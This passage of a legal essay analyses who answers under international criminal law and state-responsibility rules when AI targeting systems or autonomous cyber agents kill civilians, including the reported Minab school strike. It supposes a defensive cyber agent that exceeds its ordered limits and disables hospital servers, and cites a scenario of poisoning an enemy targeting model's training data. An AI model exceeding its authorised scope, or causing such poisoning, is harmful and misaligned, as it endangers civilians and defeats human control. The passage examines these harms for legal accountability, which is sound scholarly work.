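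The operator who launches or supervises the munition will often know less than the commander. Jain separates operators by what they know. A soldier who knows that the system will attack civilians, and intends this, has the mental element, while one with no reason to doubt the system is not culpable. Jain locates the responsibility gap in the difficult case of a soldier who has some reason to doubt the system and uses it anyway. This soldier may be negligent or reckless, or may have accepted the risk, but does not have intent under Article 30.

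An operator may also be mistaken about the target. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element. An operator who believes that a bus is a radar vehicle does not know that the target is civilian, so the mistake is a defence to the charge of attacking civilians. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are unlikely to believe an operator who claims an obviously unreasonable mistake.

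Many AI systems recommend targets and leave the attack to a human, so the machine may be the source of the human's mistake. Bo cites reporting by the magazine *+972* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said they would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. In such an attack, a human clearly directed the strike, but the human's belief about the target came from the machine.

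Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) deals with attacks of this kind, with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support. It argues that dolus eventualis or recklessness would better describe the wrong committed by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-powered attack may kill civilians. But it concludes that in most cases of human-machine teaming, even these lower standards would not be enough to convict, because working with the system changes what people perceive and understand. A person has to notice a risk to accept it, and an operator with 20 seconds and a high-confidence recommendation may not notice it. New crimes of reckless deployment would therefore apply to fewer operators than one might expect.

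Knowledge gained after the launch also does not make the launch a crime, as when an operator launches the munition in good faith and then sees it turn towards a bus. Coco suggests that an operator who has a duty to stop the system and deliberately lets it continue could be guilty by omission, although the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Bo expects failures of supervision to become the main cause of unlawful attacks as humans move into oversight roles. But Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns that the mental element may become impossible to prove once machines act too fast for effective supervision. An operator who had half a second to react can hardly have decided to let the attack continue.

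### The commander who orders the deployment

A commander may have test results, incident reports and legal advice that the operator never sees. Jain argues that such information can sometimes close the responsibility gap, because courts already infer intent from conduct and circumstances. In Jain's example, someone stabs another person in the stomach. Any reasonable person would recognise that this can kill, so a court presumes that the attacker recognised it, and then that the attacker intended to kill. The accused can rebut both presumptions.

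A court could reason in the same way about an autonomous system. It would look at what people knew about the system's performance, what precautions they took, and where they used it. If a commander must have known that the system would attack a civilian target, the court could presume that the commander intended the attack. Jain finds support in the Ntaganda judgment, which required the prosecution to prove that a reasonable person "could not have believed" that the victim was a fighter.

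Jain would infer intent only if it was impossible for a reasonable commander in the same position not to have known. A commander who merely should have known is negligent. Coco mentions a situation that could qualify, in which an army takes a system trained in one environment and uses it in another where it predictably fails. The desert-trained target recogniser over a snowbound city might be an example, but only if the commander knew about the training and the failure was almost inevitable.

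Lawyers also disagree about how well a commander needs to understand the system. Coco reports one view that users should have an advanced understanding of it. Another view is that this would be an unreasonable burden, and that courts should consider only whether users knew what effects to expect in the particular setting. The second view seems more workable, because a commander can know that a system keeps classifying buses as radars without knowing how its neural network classifies an image.

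Jain admits that inferring intent in this way turns the most extreme recklessness into intent, but doubts that there was ever a sharp line between the two. A soldier who is certain of hitting civilians, and means to, has intent. Jain thinks it would be rigid to say that a soldier who is 99, 95 or 90 per cent certain lacks it.

This is persuasive when the risk is 95 per cent, but the commander in case A faces a risk of 1 per cent at each launch, and no inference about what a reasonable person must have known can make up the difference. Jain also reads the Katanga judgment as support for an objective test. That reading is doubtful because the phrase "nigh on impossible for him or her to envisage" describes the accused's own mind, so it would not cover an unusually careless commander who did not see the danger. Jain's approach also allows for such a commander, since the accused can rebut the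 inference.

Article 25 of the Statute, which lists the ways of taking part in a crime, does not solve the problem. It makes a person liable for ordering a crime that someone then commits or attempts, but an order to destroy radars is not an order to commit a crime. It also covers committing a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Courts have applied this rule to people who act through someone else, including an innocent person who is unaware of the crime.

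Some scholars would extend this rule to AI systems, which are not criminally responsible either. Coco objects that an AI system is not a person, so someone who uses one to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that the choice between these views has little practical importance, because the user counts as a perpetrator either way. It also does not affect what the prosecution must prove about the user's state of mind.

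### The programmer

A programmer may finish a system years before the attack, perhaps before the war has started. The mental element has to exist when the programmer acts, but the programmer usually cannot know then where an army will use the system or against whom. Bo notes that the distance in time and space also makes it harder to prove that the programming caused the crime. Courts would probably examine what the programmer could foresee, which may be impossible to establish for a black-box system.

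Intent is easier to establish in cases of deliberate sabotage. Coco imagines a cyber specialist who secretly alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy then uses the system in good faith and strikes civilian areas, as the specialist intended. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, provided that manipulating the data counts as an attack. The rule on acting "through another person" might also apply, because the enemy soldiers who launched the weapon are people and the specialist used them as innocent agents.

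Coco extends the example of the general and the school with a data analyst who hides the system's false positives and a software engineer who overrides its safeguards. They could be joint perpetrators with the general if all three shared a plan that was virtually certain to result in the crime and each made a contribution without which the plan would have failed. Ordinary development teams have no such plan. Many people each make a small decision that looks reasonable, and it may be impossible to single out one of them as responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands.

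A programmer who knows and conceals that the munition in case A confuses buses with radars looks more blameworthy than the commander, who cannot find out. But Article 30 would require the programmer to be virtually certain that the army will use the munition near buses. Basing liability on the programmer's silence would also be difficult because, as Coco notes, weapon manufacturers typically have no duty of care towards the users or potential victims of their weapons.

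### Cyber operations

In December 2025, the ICC Prosecutor's office issued a Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. The bar association for lawyers at the Court (ICCBA) commented on an earlier draft, which it understood to cover crimes committed with AI.

An automated operation can therefore be a crime under the Statute. But CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. A prosecutor's policy also cannot amend Article 30, so the prosecution must still prove that a person who launched or otherwise took part in the operation had the required mental state.

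In case B, the people who released the defensive agent wanted to stop an intrusion. They did not intend to disable a hospital's servers unless they were virtually certain that the agent would do so. War crimes also require an armed conflict, which rules out war crimes charges in case C and perhaps in case B. Jain thinks criminal responsibility may be inappropriate where nobody has the required mental element, and would instead hold the warring parties themselves responsible.

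### Heller's comparison with human error

Kevin Jon Heller, who defends the use of autonomous weapons, replies that the accountability gap already exists without them. As Bo recounts his argument, soldiers do not commit a war crime when they attack a vehicle they genuinely believe to be an enemy tank, or when their normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets than humans do, which would make the gap smaller.

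Heller is right about the law, which protects both a soldier who makes an honest mistake (Article 32) and a commander whose machine makes one (Article 30). Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. In Bo's view, calling something a mistake can hide failures in how an army selects its targets.

Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. There are no good statistics on human targeting errors, and states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people choose and label the training data, and the system's output influences what other people decide. Bo worries that courts could blame the wrong person, as in some aviation accidents where the pilot was blamed although automated systems had taken over much of the control. When Bo wrote, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed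 with an AI-enabled targeting system.

Heller's comparison also leaves out what people know beforehand. A soldier who mistakes a bus for a tank usually has no warning, whereas testers can measure a munition's error rate and a commander can approve it. Heller excuses the missile operator only if the operator "did not suspect that it might malfunction", and a commander who has read the test report in case A cannot claim that. The report could be the prosecution's best evidence under the Galić standard, but it would help the defence under Article 30, because it shows that the commander had good reason to expect each munition to hit a radar.

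## Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

A commander who lacks intent under Article 30 of the Rome Statute can still be guilty under Article 28, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Lawyers call this command or superior responsibility. Vuletić's *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons* traces the modern standard to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops committed crimes in the Philippines during the Second World War. The judgment made commanders liable for crimes they had not ordered if they had failed to take measures to prevent them.

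Command responsibility appeals to writers on autonomous weapons because its fault standard is lower than intent. Military commanders are liable for crimes they "should have known" about, which the ICC treats as a form of negligence. The commander in case A was never virtually certain that the munition would hit a bus, but a court could easily find that a careful commander would have read the test report and seen the danger. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that prosecutors have often relied on the doctrine when they could not prove a leader's direct involvement, and that some writers now present it as a solution to the responsibility gap.

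### The links in Article 28

To convict a military commander, the prosecution has to establish a chain of elements.

| Link | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Command | The accused had effective command and control over the forces |
| Crime | Those forces committed, or were about to commit, a crime that the Court can try |
| Knowledge | The accused knew this, or should have known it in the circumstances |
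| Failure | The accused did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities |
| Cause (disputed) | The crime was a result of the accused's failure to exercise proper control |

Civilian superiors have more protection than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. In case B, the civilian head of an intelligence agency would therefore be harder to convict than a general who ran the same cyber agent.

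Lawyers disagree about whether the commander's failure must have caused the crime. Vuletić lists causation among the requirements, while Spadaro leaves it out of the elements common to all versions of the doctrine. Article 28 refers to crimes that are a "result" of poor control, but a failure to punish comes after the crime and cannot have caused it. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case required causation only for a failure to prevent crimes, and considered it enough that the failure had increased the risk of the crime.

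That lower standard would matter a great deal for AI, because it may be impossible to show that another month of testing would have saved the bus in case A, but fairly easy to show that it would have reduced the error rate.

### The missing crime

A superior's liability derives from someone else's crime, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it has no mental element. Command responsibility therefore does not apply when the subordinate is a machine. The "should have known" standard does not change this, because it concerns the superior's knowledge of the crime and not the requirements of the crime itself. An ordinary conviction under Article 28 involves a subordinate who meant to do wrong and a superior who was at least careless about it, and the first of these is missing when a machine replaces the subordinate.

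In case C the link is missing because an AI agent that enters a health portal in peacetime has not done anything the Rome Statute lists as a crime. It therefore makes no difference what the company's managers should have known.

Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges hold the superior responsible for the subordinates' crimes themselves. Some scholars instead regard command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty. German and Croatian law treat the negligent form as a separate and less serious offence, according to Vuletić. Even a separate offence does not remove the problem, because a duty to deal with subordinates' crimes still requires someone to commit one.

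### Treating the system as a subordinate

One way to apply command responsibility to an autonomous weapon is to treat the weapon as if it were a soldier, as Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias proposed in 2020. According to Spadaro, they argue that a commander's control over such a weapon closely resembles control over troops, because the commander can withdraw or replace it, change its operations, and limit them to a certain area, time or type of target.

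Buchan and Tsagourias draw on the law of excuses to address the problem that a weapon has no guilty mind and so commits no crime. If a soldier kills unlawfully but has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, some scholars would still hold the superior liable for failing to prevent the killing. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the physical part of the crime is enough to make the superior liable. On their view, a weapon that targets civilians meets this requirement.

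Spadaro rejects both steps. Commanders decide where and when to use all their weapons, yet nobody considers the non-autonomous ones subordinates. The ICC's trial judges listed the power to promote, discipline and investigate members of the forces among the signs of effective control, and such powers make sense only for people. A superior also has duties to punish crimes and refer them to the authorities, but a munition cannot be prosecuted.

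The point about punishment is weaker than it looks, because the same judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them, or submit them to the authorities. A commander who can recall a munition has the first ability even without the others. Some other signs of effective control, such as issuing orders and checking that the forces obey them, would fit the cyber agent in case B quite well.

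Spadaro objects to the argument from excuses because an excuse is an exception for a person who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine never has the required mental element. This objection is much harder to answer. Vuletić adds that criminal law forbids courts from extending liability by analogy.

States could still change the law. The legal scholar Peter Margulies has proposed a duty of "dynamic diligence", under which trained staff would continually adjust how people and the system work together. The commander would also have to ensure that the system's assessments were compatible with international humanitarian law (IHL) and favour systems whose outputs people can interpret. A commander who failed in any of these duties would be liable.

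Vuletić objects that civilians might die even if a commander did all this. That does not seem to be a defect, since a commander who took every required step should be acquitted. Vuletić's stronger objections are that uniform technical standards would be difficult to set, and that most commanders lack the expertise to apply them and so could often plead a mistake of fact. Spadaro worries that such changes would make whoever was nominally in control liable for any accident, regardless of fault.

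### Keeping to the human operators

The other way to fix the problem is to keep the doctrine as it is and look for a crime by a human subordinate, such as the operator or the programmer. This works in some situations. For example, if a court convicted an operator who deliberately let the munition continue towards the bus, a superior who had heard of similar incidents and done nothing could be liable under Article 28.

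Usually, though, the operator expects the munition to hit a radar and so lacks intent under Article 30. Spadaro accepts that if the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from having the required state of mind, the operator's superior is not responsible either.

A first malfunction would therefore seldom lead to a conviction, but Spadaro argues that it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. To avoid liability, the superior might then have to withdraw the system until engineers reprogram it.

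This depends on what the first malfunction revealed. If the next operator knew only the average error rate, they would still lack intent. But an operator who knew that the munition almost always attacks a certain kind of bus, and launched it over a depot full of them, would commit a crime. A superior who ignored the reports would then be at serious risk of liability. Command responsibility would also apply more widely in a court that accepted recklessness for the underlying crime, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did in the Galić case.

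Vuletić thinks that "should have known" can be enough when a commander has breached a duty that a court can assess objectively. Examples include failing to maintain the system, using it before it has been tested enough, and giving it to untrained staff. Each would be good evidence of negligence, but none would establish that the operator committed a crime, which command responsibility also requires.

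Perversely, the requirement could also let an army protect its generals by keeping error reports from its operators, because operators who never see the reports cannot have the knowledge that would make them criminals. A general who was virtually certain that the munition would hit civilians might still be liable as a direct perpetrator, but one who knew of a 1 per cent risk would not be. The phrase from Geneva, a "responsible chain of human command", does not solve this problem, because the humans in that chain can all lack intent.

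### What a distant commander has to do

Even when there is a crime, the superior is responsible only if they failed to take reasonable measures. Bemba's case shows how hard this can be to prove. His militia committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003, while he was mostly across the border in Congo. The ICC convicted him under Article 28 in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018, the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

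The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties a remote commander faces with troops in a foreign country. Bemba had limited power to investigate there and depended partly on the local authorities. The majority also objected to judging a commander with hindsight, by comparing the crimes with a list of everything he might have done. A commander may consider how measures would affect operations and choose the least disruptive one, as long as it can reasonably be expected to work. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

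The commander in case A could use this reasoning. Withdrawing the munition would leave enemy radars working and put aircrews at risk, so the commander might keep using it, but only away from roads. Under the 2018 judgment, that choice could be reasonable even if withdrawal would have been safer.

Distance is a less convincing excuse when the subordinate is software, or a person operating it. Bemba could not easily question witnesses in another country, but a commander can often read a cyber agent's logs and shut it down from anywhere. If a munition loses contact after launch, however, the commander has to take nearly all the useful measures beforehand. Spadaro suggests training operators to recognise malfunctions and deactivate the system, limiting where and for how long they use it, and requiring reports on each attack. A commander who did these things would have a strong defence, even if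 a munition later hit a bus.

### When authorisation comes long before the harm

Suppose a commander in case B authorised the cyber agent in January, and in June it disabled the hospital servers within a few seconds. The commander could say that nobody knew in January what the agent would do, and that in June it acted too fast for anyone to find out. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call this temporal displacement in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, and argue that the delay between authorising an operation and carrying it out lets a commander disclaim knowledge of the system's specific actions.

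In 2004, in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that a superior "had reason to know" of crimes, as the tribunal's statute put it, only if information actually available to the superior gave notice of offences. Malik and colleagues point out that the judges rejected an argument similar to the claim that a commander who knows what an AI system can do should have known what it would do. That claim is still open at the ICC, whose "should have known" standard is broader, but a system that acts at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm.

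The delay can also count against the commander. A superior's duty to prevent crimes continues after the authorisation, and five months of operation would normally produce records of what the agent did. Ignorance is most plausible as an excuse when the agent made no errors before the disastrous one. If it had already interfered with uninvolved networks in March, the commander would find it hard to plead ignorance in June.

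Malik and colleagues treat Article 28 as satisfied if the commander should have known what category of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against their unlawful use. This leaves out the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. A commander in case B might therefore escape liability without having to deny knowledge.

They propose a political remedy that would require a government to notify a legislative oversight body of the target scope and foreseeable collateral effects of an autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of authorising it. This would at least create a dated record of what officials expected. Of the six national oversight bodies they compared, at most one, the intelligence committees of the US Congress, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The proposal also excludes purely defensive tools, so it would not cover the agent in case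 B.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In the war's first 24 hours, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform that runs on Palantir software.

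This was not a strike by an autonomous weapon. According to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A human therefore reportedly approved the target, though perhaps without much time to check it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, describes the time operators have to review such targets as "exceedingly small".

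The intelligence used in the US strike on a school in Iran was years old. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, says that analysts had once identified the site as military, but that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that officers are expected to check old target data against newer imagery.

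Accounts of what the software did are harder to reconcile. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. But US officials cited by 凤凰网 said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

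The Pentagon could clear up some of this by releasing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. KEYT reports that investigators submitted the findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

The "should have known" standard may well apply to a superior in this case, because someone senior was responsible for making sure that staff verified old targets and acted on warnings. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. A court could treat such cuts as a superior's own failure to take reasonable measures.

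But Article 28 requires that the superior should have known about a crime, and using old data is not in itself a crime. If the officers honestly believed that the building was part of a naval base, they did not know they were attacking civilians. Without a crime by the officers, the superior would not be responsible under Article 28, however careless the supervision was.

The legal analysis depends partly on which account of the software is correct. If officers saw alerts and dismissed them, they had noticed a risk, which might be enough under the older law's "wilfully" standard. If they trusted Maven to find stale data and saw no alert, they may not have noticed any risk. In that case, the superior seems more at fault for letting staff rely on the software for a check that its maker says was not its function, but the underlying crime is even harder to find.

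A UN fact-finding mission disputes the premise that there was no crime. In September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already said that the violation could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". If the mission is right, there was an underlying crime for which superiors could be liable.

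The mission also rejected the idea that the missile was meant for a neighbouring military facility. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. That is compatible with an honest mistake, since officers can deliberately aim at a building they believe is a barracks. The distinction between aiming at a building and knowing it is civilian may explain why the mission chose a different charge for Israel's 2025 strike on Evin prison in Tehran. According to Daily Maverick, it found reasonable grounds there for the crime of "intentionally directing attacks" against a civilian object.

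"Reasonable grounds" is a standard well below the one required for a conviction. The finding also concerns a state, so a prosecutor would still have to identify an individual whose state of mind met the definition of the crime. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. As Spadaro explains, failing to take precautions in attack can make a state responsible but is not itself an international crime.

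An international court is also unlikely ever to hear the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC would need either a declaration from Iran accepting its jurisdiction or a referral from the UN Security Council, which the United States could veto. After the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, nobody even introduced a resolution in the Council, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. US courts and courts-martial can try American service members. Some other countries claim jurisdiction over war crimes committed anywhere, but they would need custody of the accused and access to the classified evidence.

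### Discipline without a war crime

The legal scholar James Kraska has proposed a wider idea of command accountability for AI weapons. According to Spadaro's summary, it reflects how militaries work and includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army can reprimand a commander or remove them from command without proving that anyone committed a war crime. US military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which might cover an officer who ignored warnings to re-verify a target.

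This fits cases A and B better than Article 28 does, because the commander's own carelessness is enough. But the army investigates itself, often in secret, and the penalties can be slight. After a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

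## When a state answers for what its AI system does

A state may be responsible for a strike or a cyber operation even if no court could convict anyone for it. The first step is attributing the act to the state, which does not require intent.

According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), it is "only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention", unless the particular duty includes a mental element. A state cannot act by itself, so a person or group of people must act or fail to act. Legal rules about their relationship to the state then determine whether the conduct is the state's.

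These rules are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly commended them to governments without deciding whether to adopt them formally. Courts still rely on them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts and other bodies referred to the Articles or their drafts. Lawyers also apply them to cyber operations. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, does so in its online guide to cyber law.

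| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, such as its armed forces |
| 5 | A body that is not an organ but has a legal power to exercise governmental authority, while it is using that power |
| 7 | The organs and bodies above when they act officially, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions |
| 8 | Private persons who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
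| 11 | Anyone, if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own |

In case B, the state's own cyber command might run the agent that disabled the hospital's servers, or the state might hire a contractor to run it. The state might also ask a group of private hackers to stop the intrusion, and the hackers might hand the task to an agent of their own.

### Organs of the state (Article 4)

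Armies and military cyber commands are organs of the state, so anyone in them who acts in an official capacity acts for the state, whatever their rank or motives. A junior technician who starts the agent therefore acts for the state just as a general would. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies this rule directly to armed forces that fight with AI.

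If a contractor only supplied the software and the cyber command runs it, Article 4 still applies, because it concerns the user and not the manufacturer. The purchase is an act of the state too. Boutin writes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state must check that a system it buys can comply with the state's international obligations, and that neither technical complexity nor secrecy excuses it from asking the supplier. If the contractor's own staff run the agent, the company is not normally a state organ, so the claim has to rest on another article.

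Private hackers are not normally a state organ either. But a state cannot escape responsibility merely by denying official status to a body that acts as one of its organs. A "volunteer" group that in practice works as a unit of the intelligence service could therefore come under Article 4.

### Public powers in private hands (Article 5)

Some private companies exercise powers that normally belong to the state. The commentary gives the example of security firms that guard prisons and may detain and discipline inmates. Another example is a hypothetical railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not.

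If a statute authorises the contractor in case B to disrupt hostile networks on the government's behalf, the contractor's use of its agent under that power is the state's conduct under Article 5. The hospital's government would not have to show that the state controlled the operation, because Article 5 applies even if the company has independent discretion. Article 5 is therefore well suited to AI agents, which companies use so that they do not have to direct every step.

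Article 5 is narrow, however. The law has to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, which an ordinary service contract might not do. The commentary also excludes laws that let citizens in general act in self-defence. A law that allowed any company to "hack back" against intruders would therefore not make the conduct of those companies' agents an act of the state under Article 5. The private hackers, whom the government approached informally, have no such legal power.

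### Officials who disobey (Article 7)

Under Article 7, a state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its officials broke the rules. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort a French national named Caire. When this failed, they took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and used means that came with it, even if they had exceeded their authority.

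Likewise, the state is still responsible if an operator at the cyber command sends the agent abroad despite orders to keep it inside the state's own networks. The same rule applies to a contractor exercising public powers but not to the private hackers, because Article 7 covers only organs, bodies with public powers, and organs that one state has lent to another (Article 6).

In each of these examples, a human disobeys orders. How Article 7 applies is less clear when the human follows orders but the machine does not operate as instructed.

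### Instructions, direction or control (Article 8)

Article 8 applies to the hackers and to a contractor without public powers. If the state instructs them to disable particular servers, using an AI agent to do it does not affect attribution.

Results that nobody ordered are harder to attribute to a state. For attribution based on direction or control, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. The commentary excludes conduct that was only incidental to the operation and escaped the state's control. If the hackers' agent disables the servers of a hospital that neither they nor their government had in mind, that government can argue that the exclusion applies. The hospital's government could reply that the operation's purpose was to disable servers, and that the agent only disabled more of them than expected. It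 is uncertain which argument would win.

Courts have also disagreed about how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's violations. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "effective control" of the operation in which the violations occurred. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted "overall control" of the group, which a state can have by helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane prefers the tribunal's test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

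That argument is only partly convincing. Article 8 is about the state's control over people, and messages or payments could prove that control even if nobody can explain what the software did. The lower threshold of the overall control test would help more where a state plans a campaign with a group and leaves the individual operations to the group. But the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so a claimant could not rely on it.

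Article 4 usually serves better than Article 8 for a claim about a state's own AI system, although Article 8 may seem a natural fit because the system's operators give it instructions and try to control it. Under Article 4, a claimant needs to show only that an organ of the state used the system, whereas Article 8 might require proof of control over the specific operation, which would be hardest when the system had done something unexpected. Article 7 also supports a claim under Article 4 but not one under Article 8. Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", so applying it to software means treating the software as a person.

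### Conduct adopted afterwards (Article 11)

A state can also adopt conduct that was not its own at the time. After militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that Iran's leaders had turned the occupation into an act of the state by approving it and deciding to prolong it.

In case B, the government might announce that the hackers had acted for the nation and tell them to keep their agent running. This would probably be adoption under Article 11. Praise alone would not be. Adoption covers only the conduct the state accepts as its own, so the government could accept the action against the intruder and disown the damage to the hospital. That would be difficult if it knew about the hospital and let the agent continue. The same reasoning applies to a contractor without public powers. A claimant doesn't need Article 11 for the cyber command's own agent, because its use was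 the state's conduct from the start.

### Whether a human has to have caused the harm

In all these situations a person uses the system, and the law attributes that person's conduct to the state. Scholars disagree about whether this way of attributing conduct still works for a highly autonomous system.

Boutin argues that attribution depends on human conduct that helped cause the breach. An operator with no real influence over the result does not meet this condition, so Boutin looks to the conduct of the people who decided to use the system.

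| How the system works | Where Boutin finds the link to the state |
|---|---|
| An operator directly controls it, as with a visual aid for someone who can also see the scene | The operator's conduct |
| It acts by itself once activated, as an air defence system can | The decision to deploy it and set its limits |
| It recommends targets and an operator decides | The operator's conduct or, if the operator's control is superficial, the decision to deploy it |
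| It is a future system that has developed beyond human control | Possibly no human conduct; the system itself could count as acting under the state's control (Article 8) |

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, although the relevant conduct may be that of decision-makers rather than operators. Boutin has a reservation about the solution for future systems, which treats an AI system as an independent agent. This treatment supports the idea that the system has moral agency or legal personality, and Boutin would rather preserve the role of humans.

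Suppose the cyber command in case B ordered its agent to act only on the intruder's machines, and the agent disabled the hospital's servers anyway. On Boutin's account, the decision to deploy the agent and set those limits would normally be enough to attribute the agent's conduct to the state. But the state could argue that an agent that ignores its limits belongs in the last row of the table, where the human link may be too weak for attribution, and this would give the state a reason to describe its own system as uncontrollable.

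Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, considers attribution to the state "unquestionable" when its armed forces use an autonomous weapon, even if the user did not intend the result. Gaeta points out that Boutin already treats the decision to deploy an air defence system as a sufficient cause of what the system does on its own. In the same sense, the decision to deploy a more autonomous weapon is a cause of what that weapon does. If causation is this broad, it adds nothing to attribution, because it is present whenever someone acting for the state has used the system.

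Gaeta also relies on the history of the Articles. Roberto Ago, the lawyer whose reports shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". On this view, attribution requires that the user was performing a function of the state, regardless of whether the user or the machine caused the breach. The agent's departure from its orders in case B would therefore not affect attribution.

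The argument is especially strong for weapons, because the rules on attacks bind the warring parties directly, whatever weapon they use. Some other rules are addressed to a particular person, such as the duty of a ship's master to rescue people at sea, and lawyers debate whether that duty applies to a ship with nobody on board. Gaeta also warns that states already reveal little about their military operations, and that letting them blame software that no one can explain would make violations even harder to establish.

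Gaeta takes a similar view of war crimes. Whoever launches an attack has performed the act of attacking, even if the weapon fails and hits civilians. If that is right, the strike on the bus in case A was the commander's act, despite the doubt Bo raised, and only the commander's state of mind remains in dispute.

Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) agrees that causation is the wrong basis for attribution. It describes Boutin as absolving the state of responsibility for fully autonomous systems, which is not quite accurate, since Boutin suggests applying Article 8 to them. Its more important objection is that the Articles attribute only human conduct, so a state can answer for the commander who deploys the system but not for the system's own acts.

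According to that critique, the existing rules are still sufficient for today's systems, because responsibility can follow from the human acts of deploying and using them. On the same account, if a future system escaped human control, a state would be responsible for failing to prevent the damage, under its duty to prevent harm to others.

This would give the hospital's government a weaker claim. The state's duty is one of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps, so it could reply that it had done its best or that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. As the critique acknowledges, the rules on cross-border harm also mostly concern physical consequences, and a server outage may not qualify. If an officer deployed the agent, it is hard to see why the claimant should have to give up the simpler argument under Article 4.

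The commentary supports Gaeta and the Verfassungsblog critique on causation, because it says that attribution does not rest on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". But it also requires an event to be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. Suppose criminals steal a copy of the cyber command's agent and use it against a hospital a year later. Few lawyers would call that attack an act of the state, even though the state built the agent and once ran it. Boutin's concern about weak links therefore has some basis, although it is more about the event's distance from the state's conduct than about the system's autonomy.

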